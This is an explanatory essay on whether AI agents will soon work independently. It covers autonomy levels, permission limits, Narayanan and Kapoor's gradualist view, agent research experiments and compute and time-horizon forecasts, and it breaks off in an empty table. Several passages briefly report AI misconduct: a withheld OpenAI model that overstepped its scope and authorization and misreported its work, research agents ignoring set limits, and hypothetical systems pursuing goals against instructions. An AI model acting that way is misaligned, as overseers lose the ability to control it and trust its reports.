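# Whether AI Will Soon Operate Independently, and How to Judge the Pace of Hidden AI Development

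## What independent operation means and where the dispute began

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs that write text, answer questions and produce computer code came into wide use in the early 2020s. At first, people mostly typed a request, read the program's reply and decided what to do with it. The companies that build these programs have since turned them into agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition of an agent. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the term for an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. An agent can take many steps before anyone looks at the result. People disagree about whether agents will soon take all the steps, over long periods or across whole jobs, and this dispute began before agents of this kind existed.

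Independent operation means that an AI system carries out work without a person directing, correcting or rescuing it along the way. People apply the phrase to quite different achievements, and much of the dispute comes from one side denying something the other never claimed.

### Four senses of independence

Suppose a customer tells an accounting software firm that invoices issued on 29 February carry the wrong due date. An engineer passes the complaint to an AI agent, which reads the code, finds the faulty date calculation, rewrites it, runs the firm's tests and hands back a working program. The agent has finished one task without help, though a person assigned the task and will judge the result.

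Now the firm asks the same agent to move the whole product to a new database, which would take a good engineer two weeks. Working for days without correction is harder because mistakes accumulate. Suppose that in each hour's worth of work, an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake it will neither notice nor fix. It will complete an eight-hour job without such a mistake about 92% of the time (0.99 to the eighth power), and an 80-hour job about 45% of the time. Real error rates vary more, and an agent that catches its own mistakes can do much better. Still, an agent that is excellent at one-hour repairs may be unreliable on a two-week job. Researchers therefore measure agents by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that they complete at a stated rate of success. In practice, people make up for agents' limits by stepping in. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's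 September account of how it uses agents in its own research, reports that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months.

Running the software team goes further, because somebody has to decide which complaints deserve attention, which features to drop, when the product is good enough to sell and what to tell a customer who is threatening to leave. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes arrangements in which a coordinating program works continuously through a list of pending tasks, and people step in only when something fails. This comes close to running the team, but a person still decides what the work is for. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it reached its goal of building a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including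 some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system can work alone for long stretches, but people at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

None of this requires the agent to have aims of its own. An agent that ran the whole team could still stop the moment the firm's owners told it to, because its aims would last only as long as the assignment. A system with lasting goals would keep working towards some end that nobody had assigned, from one job to the next and perhaps against instructions. Having such goals is separate from the ability to do larger jobs. A system could run a software team for years without them, and a fairly clumsy system could in principle have them.

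### Ability and permission

How independently an agent works also depends on what its owners allow. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement, and they treat it as a choice that developers make. They describe five levels by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that skill does not determine the level, they imagine one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. As an operator, the user plans the work and does the searching while the agent offers search terms and summaries. As a consultant, the user comments while the agent draws up the plan and carries it out. Under this definition, even a weak agent with only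 a calculator can be highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the point into a procedure for their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil. They grade what an agent can do and what it may do on separate five-step scales. The company chooses a permission level no higher than the agent's ability level, based on the risk and on whether anyone could undo a mistake. A change to program code, for example, is usually easier to reverse than a command to a chemical plant. They compare the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but must still ask for approval first. They expect most real uses to stay at the three lowest permission levels, where people do the work, make the decisions or supervise the agent as it acts.

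Anthropic has tried to measure the gap between what Claude Code, its programming agent, can do and what users let it do. It looked at turns, the stretches between the agent starting work and stopping, whether because it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, and Anthropic took this as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had moved from checking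 every step to watching for problems.

These figures come from a single product, used mostly for programming, and they are nearly a year old, so the levels have surely changed. But anyone who judges agents' abilities from everyday use will probably underestimate them. Inferring independence from a test score can just as easily lead to an overestimate. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, they should also record how much involvement the agent requires from its user.

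### The Stanford statement of 2016

The classic statement that independent AI is not near comes from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which convenes a panel of experts every five years. The first panel, which had seventeen members and was chaired by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, considered how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the panel saw no imminent threat to humankind. It wrote that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and thought it unlikely that anyone would "in the near future".

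That sentence is about lasting goals. The panel did expect machines to do a good deal of work unaided. It predicted that self-driving vehicles would soon be commonplace and that AI would replace people in some jobs, including taxi and truck driving, though in many fields it expected AI to take over tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term. A driverless taxi completes its trip with nobody at the wheel but has no goal beyond that trip. The 2016 sentence therefore doesn't contradict a forecast that agents will soon run research programmes. Nor would any amount of success at programming tasks show that the panel was wrong about goals.

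Another part of the panel's assessment has held up less well. Stone and colleagues found that no "general purpose" AI existed and that each application took years of specialised research, so they were considering a technology that would become independent one narrow application at a time. Developers now build one general model and use it for many kinds of task.

Neither "near future" nor "foreseeable future", the phrase used in later versions of the argument, specifies a number of years. A workable reading today is the next five to ten years, roughly 2031 to 2036. The choice of span changes what people are arguing about. Over one or two years, the answer depends mostly on models that developers are already training or using in private, and on whether developers meet their own schedules. OpenAI, for example, wants an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.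 Over several decades, many doubters would accept that AI will operate independently. In a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, cited in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. A person can accept that figure and still think that independent AI is not near. Five to ten years is long enough for several generations of models, and for growth in chips and spending to continue or stall, but short enough that the answer does not depend wholly on discoveries nobody has made.

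### From training to release

A model, the core of any agent, is a huge collection of numbers together with a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Developers make one in stages. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text, and it predicts each next word fragment. After every batch of predictions, a program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answers more likely. The resulting model contains a lot of information about language, code and the world, but it does little except continue whatever text it receives.

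Post-training makes a model useful. In its statement for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes this as the stage at which it fits a model to human preferences. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure marks the attempts, and a program adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Tests can automatically mark a task like repairing the invoice program, but a mark for choosing a research direction may take months to arrive, and experts may disagree about it. Developers can therefore give a model far more practice at tasks that can be marked automatically, which is probably one reason why agents are better at programming than at management.

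Gains in ability come increasingly from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on an international assessment of the field. The assessment itself, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), records that developers have also widely adopted a technique that lets a model use more computation while answering a problem, without changing its parameters.

At this point the model only produces text. To make an agent, engineers wrap it in ordinary software that runs a loop. The model writes a command, and the software executes it and returns the output as text, which the model uses to write the next command. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the job is done or a question for the user, or when it reaches a limit. The software can also enforce permissions, such as which files the agent may open and which actions need a person's approval.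 Improving the software can therefore make the agent more independent even if the model doesn't change.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in a model's development and use, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use it too.

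In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" but was better than earlier models at continuing when a task became difficult. The company held it back because of how it handled permissions and reported on its work, not for lack of ability. Outsiders could not try it, and in general they can only estimate how far a developer's internal models are ahead of its public ones.

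### Agents in December 2026

Agents now finish many well-defined tasks of several hours without help, and fail at many others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which follows a September report of the same name, says that agents working alone in October succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents managing 79% of assignments to monitor training runs and 25% of assignments to write the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people must correct, and that agents remain weak at research judgment and planning experiments. This evidence suggests that agents commonly complete single tasks unaided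 but are much less dependable over days of work without correction, and that people still run the research programme. The figures do not show whether any system has lasting goals.

People draw three conclusions about what comes next. The first is that independent AI is not near. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) presents a modern version of this view, comparing AI to electricity and the internet and rejecting the picture of it as a separate, highly autonomous species. The second is that decades of growth point to faster progress, especially if AI helps to build its successors. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an early 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, forecast that within a year or two each leading developer would have an effective workforce of tens and then hundreds of thousands, mostly agents. The third is that nobody outside the companies can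 judge the pace well, because the automation of AI research will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors", as the same essay puts it. The second and third views are compatible, and the essay includes both.

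## The case that independent AI is not near

Narayanan and Kapoor, who study AI agents at Princeton University, expect AI to change the economy over decades, perhaps as much as electricity did. "AI as Normal Technology", which they published in April 2025, presents this as the median outcome without attaching probabilities. In a 2026 interview in Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said "we're not AI skeptics". He said many things have to go right before an increase in AI's abilities affects the world, and that these would happen "over a period of decades, not months or years".

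Narayanan and Kapoor's view allows for AI far more advanced than today's, and they think its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word for a view that seems to allow systems able to replace people in much of their work within a few decades. A person could accept most of the argument and still expect agents to run research programmes by 2030. Only Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about learning, testing and research could show that independent AI is far off, because those claims concern what AI is able to do, while their claims about the spread of technology and human control concern how it is used.

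### How fast people put AI to use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models inside today's agents. Innovation turns methods into products. Diffusion happens as people and firms adopt those products and then change how they work. In the accounting software firm's case, invention produced a model that can repair code, and innovation produced an agent with a permission system. Diffusion would include rewriting the firm's test procedures and contracts, and deciding what work junior engineers should now do.

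Each process has its own speed limit, and diffusion has usually been the slowest. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who adopted electric power gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

The delay is longer still where mistakes can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 systems that predict people's behavior to help officials or companies make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most of these systems use statistical techniques that are decades old, partly because it is hard to foresee how a more complex model will fail. Epic, a medical software company, built a more complex tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.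 It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This made it look accurate on old records, but a warning is not useful in a hospital once the doctor has prescribed treatment.

They argue that ordinary uses spread slowly too. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. These figures are too old to describe how people use agents now, but they show that hundreds of millions of people can have access to an ability without using it.

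Even critics have conceded much of this. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees that AI is changing work slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the original essay, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it holds that the important question is instead whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

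Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that none of this shows the ability is far off. In their 2025 guide, they write that they expect impacts to be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They told readers who had warmed to their view after a disappointing model release that they might have misunderstood it. In a May 2026 answer to Thompson, they also said that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They rely instead on strengthening society's defences.

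AI might also speed up its own adoption. An agent that can move an accounting product to a new database can also move a customer who has stayed with an old supplier because switching was too much work, and can write the training material. This objection is strong where the delay consists of technical work. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of the delay comes from laws, institutions and the difficulty of getting many parties to change together. They give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become plain. Better models do not remove the need for a regulator's approval. But a software company founded this year has no old routines to dismantle and can organise itself around agents from the start.

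### Control as a choice

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to keep control of the AI systems they use, because a poorly controlled system would make too many errors and cost them money. They don't expect people to approve each action. If people had to, they think, either the reviewers would approve actions without checking them or the firm would lose to less careful rivals. The controls they have in mind are ones engineers already use with other complex machinery, such as auditing a system before putting it to work, monitoring it for unusual behaviour, limiting its access to what the task requires, and installing automatic cut-offs. They predict that specifying what AI should do and supervising it will make up a growing share of human jobs, much as factory work shifted from manual labour to running machines.

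This part of the view assumes that AI will not become much more capable than people who themselves use AI. If it did, a supervisor could no longer tell good work from bad. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines easily beat people at chess, where fast calculation decides the result, but they think few real tasks are like that. As a check on this assumption, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

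Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years, objected that evolution never selected people for skill at forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability was never purely biological, since people forecast with polls, training and software, and that the human standard will rise as AI improves those tools. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, both predictions, on forecasting and on persuasion, are on course to be proved false. They will be hard to test, because the people being compared with AI may use it themselves, and because the persuasion prediction covers only acts against a person's own interest. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor discount an experiment in which a model tried to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often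 donate unprompted.

People may also choose to give AI more independence. Narayanan and Kapoor call the wish to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end an "ever-present temptation" and expect the risk of accidents to limit it. That risk becomes less of a deterrent as agents become more reliable. Experienced users of Claude Code, for instance, already approve fewer individual steps than newcomers do. If an unattended agent becomes cheaper than a supervised one and makes few enough mistakes, market pressure will favour leaving it unattended. The argument about control is therefore a forecast of what people will permit, which depends partly on the abilities that control is supposed to restrain.

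### Learning outside the computer

Narayanan and Kapoor's first claim about ability is that AI can't master many jobs without practising them in the world. They picture progress in computing as a ladder on which each rung lets a programmer get a machine to do a new task with less effort. In their view, even a system at the top would still need this practice for many jobs. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, came close to needing no further work in chess, where it learned to beat any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar cycle, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which supplied better data. This took over two decades because they could not let a car learn by crashing.

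Most office work is less dangerous than driving, but mistakes still do harm, and much of what an employee needs to know is not written down. A company may have no record of which customers will forgive a late repair, or which part of the code the founder insists on checking personally. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI systems will have to learn such things separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation, because firms will be reluctant to share sensitive data and the law may forbid it. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies will limit how many can be run.

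How far this delays independent AI depends on how much learning carries over from one job to another. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a reply to the essay, and one participant in the discussion beneath it argues that people learn to drive quickly because they build on what they already know about the world. By its thousandth task, a system would likewise bring a great deal from the previous 999. General models provide some support for this. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that large language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation program, which used to be a specialised project. A newly hired engineer also arrives without the firm's unwritten knowledge and usually becomes useful within months. So if an agent can learn on the job at all, the self-driving car is a poor guide to how long it would need in an office.

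### What tests leave out

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that high benchmark scores are evidence of progress in methods but much weaker evidence of usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recalling and applying memorised material, which language models are good at. The tasks that suit benchmarks also tend to be the ones that matter least. A test of sorting legal requests by subject is easy to mark because each request has a correct answer. Automating work such as preparing legal filings is what would change the profession, but filings are hard to mark because good lawyers disagree about strategy.

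Forecasts can have the same problem. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, participants on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The site defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. A forecaster could be right about that question without predicting whether AI will replace a physicist. The same doubt applies to charts of the length of tasks that agents can finish alone.

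This criticism shows that a high score does not establish independence, but it can't show that independence is absent. Narayanan and Kapoor have since turned to testing agents on long, realistic projects. In May 2026, they and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt had grown to many thousands of lines, and Google did not define what it counted as human intervention or release the code. The agents may also have reproduced existing work, since student versions of operating systems are easy to find online. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the run added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work with little or no help on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They thereby concede that agents can sustain work without correction, at least for some kinds of software,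 which is a good part of what people mean by independent operation.

### Research inside a developer

The diffusion argument does not apply to a company that uses its own agents to build its next model, because the company does not have to wait for hospitals, courts or customers to adopt them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how quickly work at the company changed. Between 2021 and 2023, staff wrote code and documents much as people at any technology company did. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and by 2025 and 2026 they had agents that could write and edit entire files. If such agents come to do the research as well, better models could follow quickly while most of the economy carried on as before.

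Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, so the pace of research matters less than it seems to. That may be right about the economy, but it leaves open whether AI will be able to run a research programme. They also think there are limits to how fast research can go. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the technique behind current models. One design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past decade despite its known weaknesses. Johan Chu and James Evans studied more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more papers. Thousands of AI agents writing papers could make that worse. Chips and money also limit the pace of research.

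Narayanan and Kapoor also address recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more with the next generation. They expect automation to take over AI research gradually. They argue that the obstacles to powerful AI lie largely outside the system, so a model cannot remove them by improving its own design. In their 2025 guide, they said this was why they had given the subject so little space. But they acknowledged in a footnote there that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this was more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

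By the summer of 2026, the caution had moved from the footnote to the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He told the audience to take that possibility seriously, and added that no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. The emphasis has changed, but the expected timescale is still decades. *At a glance*, the index to Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, lists one from June 2026 titled "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't".

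AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes an experiment to find out how close agents are to doing research alone. The team gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, without the findings, and six days to produce a paper on each. One question called for a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other for a fault detector for a type of neural network. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had web access, computing time and $3,000 each to spend on the model. The original authors then graded the results as they would for a conference. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections.

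The two agents read the literature, set up their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, but they were poor at deciding what was worth pursuing. They came up with directions that the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Within a day they had given up their most ambitious aims, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. When AI review tools found faults in their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. They also ignored limits on the paper's length and spent less than half of their budget, and one stopped seven hours early.

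Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, includes Kapoor's view that full automation of open-ended research is still a long way off. It also includes an objection from outside the team that tighter control software around the model would solve some of the problems. That seems likely for the overlong papers and unspent money, but software can't so easily correct an agent that abandons a good idea after one bad test.

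Other experiments from autumn 2026 found a similar weakness. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement it produced, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger trial, in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's work. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. As a group, the agents checked results well when they could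 run the code, but they produced few new ideas.

These tests are the best evidence for the view that independent AI is not near, because they measure ability in the field where slow diffusion matters least. They support a narrower claim than the essay's estimate of decades. Agents in 2026 could carry out research that somebody had specified, but were poor at deciding what to do next. All the tests used models available to outsiders, and developers have since built stronger ones.

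### Abilities that current methods may lack

Some critics think that weaknesses of this kind come from how developers build models, and that more training of the same sort therefore will not fix them. The best-known doubters are the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a related gap between capability and reliability: a system may be able to do a task, but not dependably enough for anyone to trust it alone.

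In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee bases his case on how language models learn. He pasted nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay into ChatGPT, which correctly named him as the author but could not point to any phrase or habit that gave him away. Lee takes this as a sign that language models, like people, have knowledge they can't put into words. People add to this knowledge constantly, but a model acquires almost all of it in training, after which the numbers that make up the model no longer change. ChatGPT can recognise Lee's style because his work was well represented in its training data, and it would have much more trouble learning the style of a writer who began publishing last month.

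This matters a great deal in science, because a researcher running a long series of experiments develops hunches about which results look odd and which approach is going nowhere. An agent has only the text in its context window, which is the material a model can take into account at once. Lee puts this at about a million tokens (word fragments) for leading models. The agent can leave notes for itself, but they hold only what it can express in words. Lee thinks fixing this will require at least overhauling the software around the models, and perhaps replacing the transformer. He expects automated scientists eventually, but thinks they will take a while. His account would explain why the agents in the Princeton test gave up good ideas so readily, though other explanations, such as poor training in research, fit equally well.

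In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) drew a similar conclusion from how developers spend their money. He pointed to the companies they pay to build practice environments, which teach models particular skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel argued that teaching these skills in advance would make little sense if developers were close to building a system that learned as people do, because such a system would pick them up at work.

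In November 2026, Patel wrote in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" that he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it advanced so fast in mathematics. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so success in mathematics does not establish that agents can judge which research directions are promising. But models reached that level without learning from experience as people do, so the lack of a human ability is weaker evidence that independent AI is far off. A model's weights also stay fixed only until its successor is trained. A developer can train next year's model on what went wrong in this year's projects, which is slow and expensive but passes the lessons to every copy of the new model at once.

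### Erdil's forecast

In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", which Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. Erdil is a former researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at a rapidly increasing pace, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

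In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, an earlier Epoch AI debate with Matthew Barnett, Erdil explained why he expected a longer wait than many of his colleagues. Both expected AI with general human abilities to arrive, but Barnett thought it would drive substantial economic growth within 10 to 15 years, while Erdil thought this would take 30 to 35 years or more. They disagreed about agency, the ability to pursue an aim through a long and unpredictable series of steps. AI has become excellent at some specialised tasks but remains weak at acting on its own. Erdil thinks this is because agency is a much harder problem than specialised intelligence, so success at specialised tasks is weak evidence about when agency will follow. If agency is instead a skill like the others, the same record suggests a much earlier date.

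The record alone is not enough to choose between these readings, because a skill may lag either because it is hard or because it has received less attention. Developers have concentrated on agents only recently, and the long unattended runs that Narayanan and Kapoor now acknowledge are evidence against the idea that agency barely improves. The failures in open-ended research support Erdil's view. His two estimates are for different events, so they show only roughly how far he has moved, but a median 14 years away is much closer than 30 to 35 years.

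If "near" means within ten years, someone who shares Erdil's estimates can reasonably say that full automation is probably not near. His median is 2040, which puts the chance by 2036 below 50%. That chance would still be at least about 20% if systems that surpassed every expert before 2029 went on to automate the rest of human work by 2036. Someone who shares his estimates should therefore still prepare for full automation within ten years. His estimates for agents that can run a software team or a research project would presumably be earlier, because full automation is a far more demanding standard.

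## The case that past growth points to more rapid progress

Erdil's median of 2040 rests on a judgement about how hard agency is. People who expect independent AI much sooner usually begin with a chart on which some measure of computing, or of AI itself, has grown at a steady rate for years. Their argument has the same outline whichever measure they choose:

1. Some quantity, such as the computing power that a dollar buys, has grown exponentially for decades.
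2. That quantity largely determines what AI can do.
3. Nothing known will stop its growth soon.
4. AI's abilities will therefore keep rising fast.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period, so its doubling time stays constant. Forecasts based on past growth depend heavily on which quantity the forecaster picks. Records of computing power go back more than a century, but faster chips alone don't produce intelligent behavior. Tests of AI agents come much closer to measuring ability, though the best-known record of such tests starts only in 2019.

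### Computing power and the brain

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue. He later changed the period to two years. His prediction, known as Moore's law, held for more than 50 years, as The Indian Express notes in an article on the charts behind technology booms.

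The roboticist Hans Moravec went beyond Moore's forecast about chips by estimating how much computing a brain does. In a 1998 essay, "When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?", he started from the retina, which detects edges and movement before passing signals on. He judged that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the same job. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina's processing tissue, so he scaled the figure up to roughly 100 trillion instructions per second and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. His forecast also depended on software keeping pace, and he argued that AI programs had tended to improve as quickly as researchers got faster computers.

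The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the trend in computing power per dollar back to the mechanical calculators of around 1900, which were followed by relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and modern chips. Each technology had taken over as the previous one neared its limits, so he thought growth could outlast Moore's law. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, and expected a $1,000 computer to match that speed by about 2020. He thought researchers would find the software partly by scanning brains and copying how they work.

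Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, took the argument from Kurzweil. According to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, Legg read Kurzweil's book in 2001 and accepted its claims that computing power and the world's supply of data would grow exponentially for at least a few decades. At the end of 2011, he wrote on his blog that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. By October 2023, he thought that computers were already powerful enough and that the next step was to train models on more data than a person could experience in a lifetime.

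In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it takes to train a mind, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had asked how much computing power it takes to run one. Her draft report used several biological comparisons, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computation a brain performs in its first billion seconds, or about 30 years, which comes to 10^24 operations at a rate of 10^15 a second. The highest, about 10^41, was the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. Estimates for training a neural network of roughly the brain's size fell in between. She combined these anchors with forecasts of cheaper chips, better training methods and larger budgets, and reached a median of about 2050 for AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Two years later she moved it to about 2040. Cotra assumed that enough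 training, with methods not very different from those of 2020, would produce such AI. Her lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so the date depended heavily on how much weight she gave each one.

Since about 2010, the computation used to train AI systems has grown much faster than chips have improved. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, estimates the computation used to train 121 milestone systems built between 1952 and 2022. That computation doubled every 17 to 29 months until about 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and every 4 to 9 months once researchers took up deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Over a decade, doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by 32, while doubling every six months multiplies it by about a million. In 2024 Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, estimated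 that training computation for leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year, which means doubling every five or six months.

Much of the extra speed came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer, so the recent trend depends on budgets as well as engineering. Forecasters can use the trend to judge models' ability only if more training computation reliably makes models better. So far it has, at least in the sense that models' errors in predicting text fall by regular amounts as computation grows. Scott Alexander defends trend-based forecasting in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), but he says nobody understands why this regularity holds or whether it might stop.

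### From a 40-hour task to a year's work

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures ability directly instead of inferring it from hardware. It tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes human experts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the results at a 50% success rate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

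This short list shows more than one trend. The horizon doubled about every 5.3 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and every three months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months for models since 2019. The Indian Express reports a doubling every three to four months for the more recent period.

To turn such a trend into a date, a forecaster needs a starting point and a target. One recent starting point is Benjamin Todd's estimate, reproduced in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the most powerful available models can finish tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, inferred this from Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR did not measure it. The inference works because horizons have risen with such scores. Among the models METR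 tested, about five points on Epoch AI's version of the index corresponded to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success.

If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026, it has to grow 50-fold to reach a working year of 2,000 hours, which takes about 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 20 months, until mid-2028. At 7 months per doubling, it would take about 40 months, until early 2030.

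There is some reason to doubt the starting point. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used the same kind of inference to estimate about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When METR tested the model, it found about 16 hours at 50%, the figure Marcus discusses in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Naam's version of METR's chart shows 4 hours at 80%. Using these measurements, dated to the model's appearance in April 2026, changes the dates less than one might expect.

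| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Date if each takes 3.6 months | Date if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
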